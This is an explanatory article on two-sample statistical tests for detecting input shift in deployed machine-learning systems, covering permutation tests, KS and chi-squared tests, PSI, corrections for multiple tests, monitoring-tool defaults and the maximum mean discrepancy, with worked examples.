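# Two-sample tests for detecting changed inputs to deployed AI systems

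## The question a two-sample test answers

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution, meaning a source that produces each value with a fixed frequency. Statisticians developed the basic forms in the first half of the twentieth century for measurements such as human height. Teams that run machine-learning models now use the same tests for monitoring, comparing recent inputs with inputs from a period when the model worked acceptably. A difference too large to put down to chance is a reason to investigate.

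### Monitoring before the answers arrive

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites in London. Between November 2023 and February 2024, the system scored mammograms without affecting anyone's care. It takes years to find out whether its scores were right, because women in the UK are screened every three years and a cancer the system misses may surface only between two visits or at the next one. In the retrospective part of the study, the researchers therefore followed women for up to 39 months before judging whether a mammogram had been read correctly.

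The team wanted a first verdict after about two weeks. It looked at the recall rate, the share of women whom the system would call back for further examination, because this can be measured without a diagnosis. At one screening service the system would have recalled 11.3% of women, against 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The team had used images from around 2016 to choose the score that triggers a recall, and that threshold no longer suited the images of 2023. Equipment was probably part of the reason. In the retrospective data the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older one. After the team made the threshold stricter, the system's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second.

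Such delays are also common outside medicine. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give three commercial examples. A bank may confirm a fraud only when a customer complains or reverses a charge, a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a loan defaults months after the lender approved it. The inputs, however, are available as soon as the model runs. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation and found that missing inputs and late-arriving data gave early signs of trouble, while monitoring based on patient outcomes lagged.

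The London team compared a single number, the recall rate, with a target it had set in advance. A two-sample test can compare much more than one rate, and the user chooses its false-alarm rate.

### Samples, hypotheses and errors

The **reference sample** is the set of inputs that the monitoring team treats as normal, usually from validation or the first months of deployment. The **deployment sample** is the set of recent inputs that the team compares with it, such as everything that arrived last week. The reference sample comes from a distribution P, and the deployment sample comes from a distribution Q. An **input shift** has occurred if P and Q differ, whether or not the correct answers also change.

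Nobody observes P or Q directly. Two samples from the same distribution also differ a little, just as two handfuls from one bag of mixed sweets do, so the mere existence of a difference proves nothing. The test therefore starts from a **null hypothesis**, here that P = Q, and measures how surprising the data would be if it were true. This takes a **test statistic**, one number computed from both samples that tends to grow as they become less alike. The difference between their averages is a simple choice. The **p-value** is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a common misreading.)

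The user fixes a **significance level** in advance, often 5%, and the test raises an alarm if the p-value is at or below it. That level caps the false alarm rate for a single test. A team that tests every week at 5% should expect two or three false alarms a year even from a stable system, so continuous monitoring needs methods designed for it.

The opposite error is failing to raise an alarm when the inputs have changed. **Power** is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a given shift has occurred. It depends on the shift, the sample size and the statistic, so a test can have excellent power against blurred images and almost none against a slightly older patient population. When a test raises no alarm, there may be no shift, or there may be too little data to detect it.

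### The permutation test

To calculate a p-value, we need to know how large the statistic tends to be when the null hypothesis holds. For some statistics, a formula gives this. The permutation test gets it from the data and works for any statistic.

In *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests*, Hemerik and Goeman (2019) use as their typical case a thought experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Fisher imagined having the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen and proposed to test whether the two populations were alike.

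1. Compute the statistic on the two samples as they are. Fisher used the absolute difference between the average heights.
2. Pool all the values and forget which sample each came from.
3. Deal the pooled values out again into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat this for every possible division. The p-value is the share of divisions whose statistic is at least as large as the original one.

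A very small case can be done by hand. Suppose the reference sample is 1, 2, 3 and the deployment sample is 4, 5, 6. The averages are 2 and 5, so the observed difference is 3. There are 20 ways to split six values into a first group of three and a second group of three, and they give these differences:

| Absolute difference between averages | Number of splits |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 2 |
| 1.67 | 4 |
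| 1 | 6 |
| 0.33 | 6 |

Only the original split and its mirror image, with 4, 5, 6 in the first group, reach 3, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. No arrangement of six distinct values can separate the groups more cleanly, so a test at the 5% level can never raise an alarm here. Replacing 4, 5, 6 with 400, 500, 600 would leave the p-value at 0.10, because the observed split would still be one of the two most extreme among the 20. The test therefore has zero power against any shift of this kind, however large.

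One more value on each side changes that. Eight values split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so complete separation gives p = 2/70, about 0.03. But if the values are 1 to 8, swapping the 4 and the 5 between the groups raises the p-value to 4/70, about 0.06, and the alarm disappears. Only complete separation triggers an alarm, so the nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate of about 2.9%.

The procedure works because, under the null hypothesis, the labels "reference" and "deployment" are arbitrary. If all the values are independent draws from one distribution, every way of dividing them between the two groups is equally likely, so the observed division has at most a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove this for any statistic and any exchangeable data, meaning data whose orderings are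 all equally probable. Real inputs can violate this condition, for instance when the same patient appears several times, and the test then needs to be modified.

Realistic samples can be divided in far too many ways to try them all, so software draws a random selection of divisions. If M random shuffles produce b statistics at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + M). With 999 shuffles and 12 such statistics, that is 13/1000, or 0.013. The added 1 counts the observed division. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that without it, the p-value could be exactly zero even when nothing had changed, and the guarantee would fail. The shuffles must also come from the full set of possible divisions. Some published studies used only "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of each group into the other, but Hemerik and Goeman warn that this tends to produce far too many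 false alarms.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Power depends on whether the statistic responds to the change that occurred. For example, if the reference sample is 3, 3, 4, 4 and the deployment sample is 0, 0, 7, 7, both average 3.5. The difference between averages is zero, so every shuffle produces a difference at least as large, and the p-value is 1. A statistic that measured spread would have picked up the change.

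### A changed batch and a single odd input

Many deployed systems already have a filter that checks each input on arrival and flags unusual ones, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a mammography model. This is called outlier detection, or out-of-distribution detection. It is closely related to shift detection. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that shift detection becomes anomaly detection when the deployment sample contains only one item. The permutation argument still applies in that case. The p-value for one suspiciously large value is the share of all values, including that one, that are at least as large.

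This kind of filter can miss a serious change. Suppose a hospital validates a model on patients of all ages and then uses it mainly on the elderly. Each elderly patient's scan looks like scans in the reference sample, so the filter flags nothing. But if the model does worse on older patients, its average performance will be lower than it was in validation.

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, showed the effect with handwritten digits. They took ODIN, a widely used detector that flags images on which a classifier has low confidence, and set it to flag about 5% of ordinary images. When they trained the classifier on every digit except 5 and then presented 5s, the detector flagged 80% of them. When they trained a classifier on all ten digits and then presented only 5s, the detector flagged 4%, no more than it would flag among ordinary images, even though the other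 nine digits had disappeared.

A two-sample test can detect a change in proportions that a detector examining one image at a time would miss. If a tenth of the reference images are 5s, a batch of 100 new images should contain about 10, give or take 3 or so. A batch with 30 is very unlikely under the null hypothesis, even though each of the 30 is a normal 5. But a two-sample test is a poor way to catch one corrupted scan among ten thousand, because a single scan barely moves any average, so a careful operator would run both kinds of check.

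### Choosing a representation and a test

The digit example was easy because someone could count the 5s. In practice, often nobody has recorded the property that changed, and a mammogram reaches the computer as millions of pixel values. Every method for detecting input shift therefore involves choosing a **representation**, the numbers to which each input is reduced before testing, and a test that compares the two resulting sets of numbers. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) likewise describes its detectors as a feature extractor followed by a test statistic.

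A representation can be as crude as the average brightness of an image, or it can be the raw pixels. Very often it is an **embedding**, the list of numbers that a trained neural network computes for an input. For example, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs converts each photograph into an embedding of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, then uses the embedding to pick a label. The individual numbers seldom have an obvious meaning, but photographs with similar content usually have similar embeddings, so distances between embeddings are more informative than distances between pixels.

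If P = Q, then the representations of the two samples also share one distribution, provided that the same fixed procedure computes both. Evidence of a difference between the representations is therefore evidence of an input shift. But the representations can share a distribution even when the inputs have shifted, because reducing the inputs discards information. For example, if a software update began to mirror every mammogram left to right, average brightness would stay the same, and a test on brightness would have no power against the change even with a million images. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases can be constructed for the reductions they study, but guess that they are very rare unless an adversary designs them. That guess is plausible for a rich embedding and much less so for a single summary number.

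### Input shift and accuracy

A test of inputs alone cannot show whether the model's accuracy has fallen, because it does not compare the model's outputs with correct answers, and either inputs or accuracy can change without the other.

In the London screening trial, the images had changed enough that the system's existing threshold produced a recall rate two to three times that of human readers. But the system still ranked cancerous breasts above healthy ones as well as before. Its area under the curve, a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.98 on both the old and the new data, though the new figure is based on only 73 cancers and a short follow-up.

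The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than five million people. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18.3% of the patients marked as high-risk in 2016 were admitted or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those marked in 2020. Most of the changes in the inputs came between 2019 and 2020, during the pandemic, but the figure had already fallen to 15.7% for the scores of December 2019. The outcome had become rarer by then, and a comparison of inputs could easily have missed that change.

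More elaborate statistics do not remove the difficulty. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs under every kind of shift, so each method depends on an assumption about what changed. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening drops. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a failed database join may have filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever.

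Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, in two ways. A method that assumes the customers changed was off by 0.01 on average when they had, and by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method that assumes the recording changed was off by 0.41 when the customers had changed, and by 0.05 when the join had failed. An engineer who sees only the drop in activity can't tell which estimate to trust, and has to inspect the pipeline or wait for the cancellations.

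## Testing one feature at a time, from the 1930s to current monitoring tools

The simplest way to look for an input shift is to test each feature separately, and many monitoring tools still do this. A feature is one input variable, such as a patient's age or the model of scanner that took an image. When the test on one feature raises an alarm, the engineer knows which column of the data to inspect.

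### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The standard test for numerical features is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which the Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed in the 1930s. It compares cumulative distributions. The cumulative distribution of a sample, written F(z), is the share of its values at or below z. If 62% of the patients in the reference sample are aged 60 or under, and only 50% of recent patients are, the gap at 60 is 0.12. The KS statistic D is the largest gap at any value:

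D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_deployment(z)|

Unlike a difference between averages, D responds to a change in spread. For the earlier samples 3, 3, 4, 4 and 0, 0, 7, 7, D is 0.5, because half of the second sample lies below 3 and none of the first does.

For continuous features, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis does not depend on the feature's own distribution, so the same alarm threshold applies to ages, incomes and temperatures. With n reference inputs and m deployment inputs, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). This threshold is 0.061 with 1,000 inputs in each sample and 0.002 with a million, so very large samples trigger alarms over differences too small to matter.

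The test is weak at the extremes of a distribution. If a faulty sensor starts to return 9999 for 3% of inputs, the cumulative share changes by at most 0.03, half the change needed to trigger an alarm with 1,000 inputs per sample. *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide to NannyML's open-source monitoring library, lists this insensitivity among the test's drawbacks.

### The chi-squared test

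For categories, the usual choice is the chi-squared test, which the British statistician Karl Pearson published in 1900. It compares the count in each category with the count to expect if both samples had the same proportions. Suppose a hospital has three models of scanner, and each sample contains 1,000 images:

| Scanner | Reference | Deployment | Expected in each | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
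| A | 500 | 450 | 475 | 2.63 |
| B | 400 | 420 | 410 | 0.49 |
| C | 100 | 130 | 115 | 3.91 |

Each category's contribution is the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count and summed over the two samples. The contributions total 7.03, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 5.99 for three categories, so the test raises an alarm (p = 0.03).

Scanner C's share rose by three percentage points and scanner A's fell by five, but C contributes more to the test statistic because its expected count is smaller. This makes the test sensitive to changes in rare categories. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* warns of false alarms when a feature has many rare categories, and advises against the test for such features unless the sample is very large.

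### Distances with a conventional cut-off

Banks mostly use a different measure, the population stability index (PSI). Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace it to a 1994 work by Lewis on credit scoring. Lenders use it to check that current borrowers resemble the ones on whom they built a scoring model. The analyst sorts the feature into bins and compares the share p_j of the reference sample in each bin with the share q_j of the recent one:

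PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) × ln(q_j / p_j)

Lewis suggested that a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model.

For the scanners, the PSI is 0.014, far below the first cut-off, although the chi-squared test raised an alarm on the same counts. The disagreement comes from the threshold, because the two measures contain nearly the same information. Multiplying the PSI by nm/(n + m), here 500, gives 7.06, almost exactly the chi-squared value. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites a proof that a suitably rescaled PSI follows the chi-squared distribution in large samples. With three categories and 1,000 inputs per sample, a PSI of 0.10 corresponds to a p-value of about one in 70 billion.

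In small samples, the same cut-offs produce too many false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from an unchanged population with ten equally likely categories. The PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of trials with 50 inputs and in 0.9% with 100. They also object that the rule misses real changes in large samples. When the true divergence was 0.1, only 0.03% of samples of 500 reached 0.25. This objection is weaker, because 0.1 is well below the cut-off and the model would not need rebuilding under Lewis's rule.

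Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, give a real example of the small-sample problem, using a weekly PSI for the number of credit inquiries on loan applications. The PSI jumped in April 2020, when lockdowns cut the volume to as few as 82 applications in a week, but the confidence band around that value was very wide. From May onwards the PSI was lower but remained elevated, and its whole band was above zero, which they interpreted as a real shift. The bands are a useful but rough check, because the PSI cannot be negative and random variation therefore always pushes it above zero.

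The PSI also becomes infinite if a category appears in only one of the samples. The **Jensen–Shannon distance** avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS distance = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)), where KL(P, M) = Σ p_j × log(p_j / m_j)

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Its value for the scanners is 0.05, below a common cut-off of 0.1.

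The **Wasserstein distance** needs no bins. For a single feature, it is the area between the two cumulative curves, which equals the average distance values must move to turn one sample into the other. It therefore depends on both how many values move and how far. If the faulty sensor normally reads about 100, changing 3% of its readings to 9999 produces a distance of about 297, which is easy to notice. Sensitivity to how far values move also makes the measure unstable for features with occasional extreme values, such as income.

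Another measure for categories is the **L-infinity distance**, the largest change in any one category's share. It is 0.05 for the scanners because A's share fell by five percentage points.

| Measure | Feature | Usual rule for an alarm | Known false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS test | numerical | p-value below 0.05 | yes |
| Chi-squared test | categorical | p-value below 0.05 | yes, if counts are not too small |
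| PSI | either, in bins | above 0.10 or 0.25 | no |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | either, in bins | above 0.1 | no |
| Wasserstein distance | numerical | above 0.1, after rescaling | no |
| L-infinity distance | categorical | the user chooses | no |

A permutation test can turn any of these distances into a test with a known false-alarm rate.

### Fifty features, one alarm

A model with 50 features needs 50 tests. If the features are independent and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A team that runs the tests weekly would investigate a false alarm almost every week. Correlated features produce false alarms in clusters, but the average stays at 2.5 per week.

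The **Bonferroni correction** divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 features is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.001. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most 5%, no matter how the features depend on one another.

This reduces the test's power. With 1,000 inputs per sample, the KS gap needed for an alarm rises from about 0.061 to about 0.087. For a feature with a normal distribution (a bell curve), these gaps correspond to shifts in the average of about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. A team would need about 2,060 inputs in each sample to bring the threshold back down to 0.061.

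**Holm's procedure** (1979) gives the same guarantee, also under any dependence between the tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, then 0.05/48, and so on, flagging features until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** (1995) instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged features that have not changed. It finds the largest rank k at which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/50, and flags the k features with the smallest p-values.

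Suppose the five smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0004, 0.00101, 0.0028, 0.0039 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05:

| Procedure | Thresholds, from the smallest p-value up | Features flagged | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 for all | 5 | no overall guarantee |
| Bonferroni | 0.001 for all | 1 | any |
| Holm | 0.001, 0.00102, 0.00104, … | 2 | any |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, … | 4 | independence, or certain kinds of positive dependence |

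A stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg works under any dependence between the tests. For 50 tests, it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50, which is about 4.5.

The choice matters less when the team wants only a single yes-or-no alarm. Holm and Bonferroni then always give the same result, since both raise an alarm exactly when the smallest p-value is at most 0.001. Holm can identify more of the features responsible than Bonferroni can. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for identifying these features when there are many tests.

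None of these procedures is good at detecting a small change spread over many features. Fisher's method is much better because it combines all the p-values into one statistic, −2 × Σ ln p. If the tests are independent, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution under the null hypothesis, with two degrees of freedom per test. If all 50 p-values were 0.2, no procedure in the table would flag anything, but Fisher's statistic would be 161, above the threshold of 124, and the combined p-value would be about 0.0001.

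This calculation requires the tests to be independent. If the 50 columns were copies of one another, they would provide no more evidence than a single column, and the correct p-value would still be 0.2. Doubling the average p-value gives a valid combined p-value under any dependence, but here the result is 0.4, which raises no alarm. Rabanser and colleagues ran a KS test on each dimension of compressed images and chose the Bonferroni correction because they could not assume much about how the tests depended on one another.

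### Experiments on correction rules

Features are usually correlated, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) give an extreme example in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*: a KS test on each of the two probabilities from a binary classifier. These always sum to 1, so both tests give the same result, and Bonferroni unnecessarily halves the false-alarm rate to 2.5%.

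To fix this, they measured the dependence instead of guessing it. They split the reference data at random 100 times, ran the full set of tests on each split, and took the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the new threshold. In trials on 21 tabular datasets with ten types of simulated shift, the most accurate detector overall used this adjustment and combined tests on the features with tests on the model's predictions. A 5% quantile from 100 splits depends on only about five of them, so a precise false-alarm rate requires more splits.

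*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) compares correction rules directly. The simulation had 20 features, of which five had changed, and 1,000 inputs per sample:

| Procedure | False discovery rate | Share of changed features detected |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.2% | 99.8% |
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.8% | 91.2% |

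The results follow the order that theory predicts, and Benjamini–Hochberg has much more power than Bonferroni. But the 26.2% false discovery rate looks too high. Testing fifteen unchanged features at an exact 5% level would produce 0.75 false flags on average alongside the five true ones, for a false discovery rate of about 11%. The individual tests may have raised more false alarms than their nominal level allows. The simulation also covers only one size of shift, so the exact gain from Benjamini–Hochberg will differ for other sizes.

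### What monitoring tools do by default

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) complains that drift-detection pipelines rarely include such corrections. The defaults of four open-source tools mostly bear this out.

**Alibi Detect**, from the company Seldon, is the exception. Its KS detector runs one test per feature and returns a single alarm for the batch. Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks* lists the defaults as a significance level of 0.05 and the Bonferroni correction. Users can switch to a false-discovery-rate correction. They can also ask for a separate result on each feature, but the software then applies no correction, according to Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*. A related detector for mixed tables uses KS tests for numerical features and chi-squared tests for categorical ones.

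The method **Evidently** uses depends on sample size. According to Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*, for up to 1,000 rows it uses the KS test for numbers, the chi-squared test for categories and a z-test for features with two values, all at the 0.05 level. Above 1,000 rows it uses the Wasserstein distance for numbers and the Jensen–Shannon distance for categories, with a cut-off of 0.1. The switch is a reasonable way to ignore trivial differences in large samples, but it is abrupt. The scanner example would raise an alarm with 1,000 reference images but not with 1,001 in the same proportions.

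The monitoring tool Evidently reports a shift in the whole dataset when half of the columns have shifted. If 50 independent features each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of 25 false alarms would be negligible. But a drastic change in 24 of the 50 would not count as a dataset shift, so a team that relies on this summary also needs to read the results for individual columns.

**NannyML** divides the data into chunks, such as weeks, and compares each chunk with the reference data. *Source code for nannyml.drift.univariate.calculator* (Nuyttens) sets the Jensen–Shannon distance as the default for all features. According to NannyML's *Thresholds*, the software first computes this distance for chunks of the reference data, then raises an alert when a later chunk's distance exceeds the mean of those distances by more than three standard deviations. NannyML previously used a fixed cut-off of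 0.1. The newer rule is better because it adapts to each feature's normal variation, but it needs enough reference chunks to estimate that variation.

NannyML issues a separate alert for each feature in each chunk. If the distances were normally distributed, about one in 740 would exceed the limit by chance, and with 50 independent features, roughly one chunk in 15 would contain at least one false alert. NannyML does not merge the alerts into one alarm, but it can rank features by how many alerts they have caused or by how closely their drift follows changes in the model's performance.

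**TensorFlow Data Validation**, part of Google's machine-learning software, uses the L-infinity distance for categories and an approximate Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance) for numbers. Users set the cut-off for each feature, which according to TensorFlow takes domain knowledge and experiment. The version for the BigQuery database has a default cut-off of 0.3, according to Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*. At that setting, a category's share would have to rise or fall by about 30 percentage points to trigger a warning.

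TensorFlow's drift check compares consecutive spans of data, such as one day with the next, so it can miss gradual change. If a category's share rises by one percentage point a day for a month, no two consecutive days differ by much. The library's separate comparison of training data with live data is better at detecting slow shifts.

Evidently and NannyML both discard missing values before comparing distributions, so a feature that is suddenly empty in 40% of records may raise no alarm if the remaining values look normal. Kopanitsa found that missing inputs were an early sign of trouble in deployed medical systems. Evidently AI recommends a separate test on the share of missing values, and any team that uses these defaults should add one.

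### A change that no single feature shows

Even with a perfect correction, testing features one at a time misses any change in how they relate to each other. For example, two features, X and Y, might each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both the reference and deployment samples. If their correlation is 0 in the reference sample, a high X does not help predict Y. If it rises to 0.8 in the deployment sample, high values of X usually come with high values of Y.

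The share of inputs on which both features are above average rises from 25% to about 40%, and the share on which only one is above average falls from 50% to about 20%. But each feature's own distribution is unchanged, so KS tests on X and Y will raise alarms only at their false-alarm rate, even with a million inputs. The PSI, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances between the old and new distributions of each feature are all zero.

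A software error can easily cause the opposite change. If a faulty database join attaches each customer's income to another customer's record, the income column contains the same values in a different order. Every correlation between income and the other features disappears and the model's predictions may become useless, but all the single-feature statistics stay the same.

An engineer who suspected the problem could test the difference X − Y as a new feature. Its standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 0.63 when the correlation rises to 0.8, which produces a KS gap of about 0.18, far above even the Bonferroni threshold. But the engineer would have to know which pair to test. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, each pair could need several such combinations, and some changes appear only when three or more features are tested together.

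## The maximum mean discrepancy, from 2006

Statisticians had tests that compare whole inputs, not just single features, long before anyone monitored machine-learning models. Friedman and Rafsky (1979), in *Multivariate Generalizations of the Wald-Wolfowitz and Smirnov Two-Sample Tests*, pooled the two samples and joined the points with a minimal spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them all. If the distributions differ, fewer links run between reference points and deployment points. Henze (1988), in *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test*, counted how often a point's nearest neighbours belong to its own sample. Both counts respond to changes in how features relate to each other. Henze and Penrose (1999), in *On the Multivariate Runs Test*, proved that the spanning-tree test can detect any difference between two densities if the samples are large enough.

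The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses averages of similarity scores instead of counts. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues proposed the test in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (2006) and set out the full theory in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). The method gives a yes-or-no answer, an estimate of how far apart the distributions are, and a function that shows where they differ.

### Similarity within and between samples

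A **kernel** is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are and has the form of an inner product. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between the inputs. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The user sets the width σ, which determines how quickly the kernel falls, and a poor choice can greatly reduce the test's power.

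If both samples come from one distribution, a reference input should be as similar to a deployment input, on average, as it is to another reference input. The squared MMD measures any departure from this:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent inputs from the reference distribution P, and y and y′ are independent inputs from the deployment distribution Q. With n reference inputs and m deployment inputs, the usual estimate is:

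MMD² ≈ 1/(n(n−1)) × Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) × Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) × Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity over all pairs of different reference inputs. The second term is the same average for the deployment inputs. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference input and a deployment input.

For a small example that can be worked by hand, suppose the reference sample is 0 and 1, the deployment sample is 3 and 4, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2).

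| Pair | Samples | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | both reference | 1 | 0.6065 |
| 3 and 4 | both deployment | 1 | 0.6065 |
| 1 and 3 | one of each | 2 | 0.1353 |
| 0 and 3 | one of each | 3 | 0.0111 |
| 1 and 4 | one of each | 3 | 0.0111 |
| 0 and 4 | one of each | 4 | 0.0003 |

The four cross-similarities average 0.0395, so the estimate is 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.0395, or about 1.13.

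The sums leave out each input's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would inflate the first two terms even if nothing had changed. Including it here would give 1.53 instead of 1.13. Without it, the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but it can be negative. Regrouping the four points as 0 and 3 against 1 and 4 gives −0.65, and regrouping them as 0 and 4 against 1 and 3 gives −0.48. These two values and the original 1.13 average zero, as they should when the labels are arbitrary. The permutation p-value is 2/6, so four points are far too few for an alarm.

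The MMD can detect the change that every single-feature test in the previous section missed, where two standard normal features went from uncorrelated to a correlation of 0.8. With the same kernel, the three averages are 0.3333 within the reference distribution, 0.3941 within the deployment distribution and 0.3459 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.036. If the distribution had not changed, the estimate from 200 inputs in each sample would exceed roughly 0.007 only 5% of the time. The test would therefore almost always raise an alarm, and the engineer would not need to know which pair of features to examine.

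A kernel can also compare data other than lists of numbers, such as strings of text. Gretton and colleagues used a kernel for graphs to match groups of proteins between two datasets, which none of the competing tests in their study could do.

### Mean embeddings and the witness function

For a kernel k, each input x has a vector φ(x) such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). For the Gaussian kernel, this vector has infinitely many components and is easier to picture as a smooth, bump-shaped curve centred on x. The **mean embedding** of a distribution is the average of the bumps for all its inputs, and it looks somewhat like a smoothed histogram. The MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q. Squaring that distance and expanding it gives the three averages in the formula, so there is no need to compute the vectors themselves.

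The name comes from an equivalent definition. Take a function f that assigns a number to every input, and compare its average over P with its average over Q. The MMD is the largest difference that any permitted function can achieve:

MMD = max over f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of E[f(x)] − E[f(y)]

The permitted functions are weighted sums of kernel bumps, and limits of such sums, with norm ‖f‖ at most 1. This set is the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm is larger for functions that are tall or change abruptly. Without the bound, multiplying f by a thousand would multiply the difference by a thousand, and a function with a spike at every reference input could separate any two samples.

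For any permitted f, the difference between the averages equals the inner product of f with the difference between the mean embeddings. This inner product is largest when f has length 1 and points in the same direction as the difference between the mean embeddings. The maximum is therefore the distance between the mean embeddings.

This best function is called the **witness function**. Apart from scaling, its value at a point t is the average similarity of t to the reference inputs minus its average similarity to the deployment inputs. In the four-point example, it is 0.86 at 0.5, zero at 2 and −0.86 at 3.5. For the two correlated features, it is about −0.08 where both equal 1.5, because such inputs have become more common, and about +0.08 where one is 1.5 and the other −1.5.

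Gretton and colleagues plotted the witness function for a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The function was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. An engineer investigating an alarm can likewise start with the recent inputs where the witness function is most negative.

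The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the Wasserstein distance fit the same definition with other sets of permitted functions. The Wasserstein distance uses functions with a slope of at most 1, and the KS statistic uses functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1. The kernel version is practical because the maximum has a simple formula in any number of dimensions.

### Characteristic kernels and their limits

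The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. With the linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy for single numbers, the mean embedding is the ordinary mean, so the MMD is the difference between the two means. It is zero for the earlier samples 3, 3, 4, 4 and 0, 0, 7, 7 if we treat them as complete distributions. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects a change in variance, but not a change in the tails that leaves the mean and variance the same. The Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an estimate of 1.06 for the same two samples.

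A kernel is **characteristic** if no two different distributions share a mean embedding. The MMD is then zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic for inputs that are lists of numbers. A test with a characteristic kernel is consistent, meaning that for any fixed difference between P and Q, its power approaches 100% as the samples grow.

Consistency is a limited guarantee because it does not specify how much data a test needs to detect a given change. Gretton and colleagues show that no sample size is enough for any test to detect every change. Suppose P is a continuous distribution. Draw a million inputs from P, and let Q be the distribution that picks one of them at random. A sample of 1,000 from Q has a better than 60% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample of P, although the two distributions are quite different.

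The MMD is also weak against changes that affect only a few inputs. If Q replaces a share ε of the inputs with something else, the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel is at most 2ε², however unusual the replacements are. A faulty sensor that corrupts 3% of readings can therefore raise the squared MMD to at most 0.0018. For a single standard normal feature, a kernel with σ = 1 and 1,000 inputs per sample, the 5% threshold is about 0.0015, so the test would catch the fault only about half the time, while a count of impossible values would catch it immediately.

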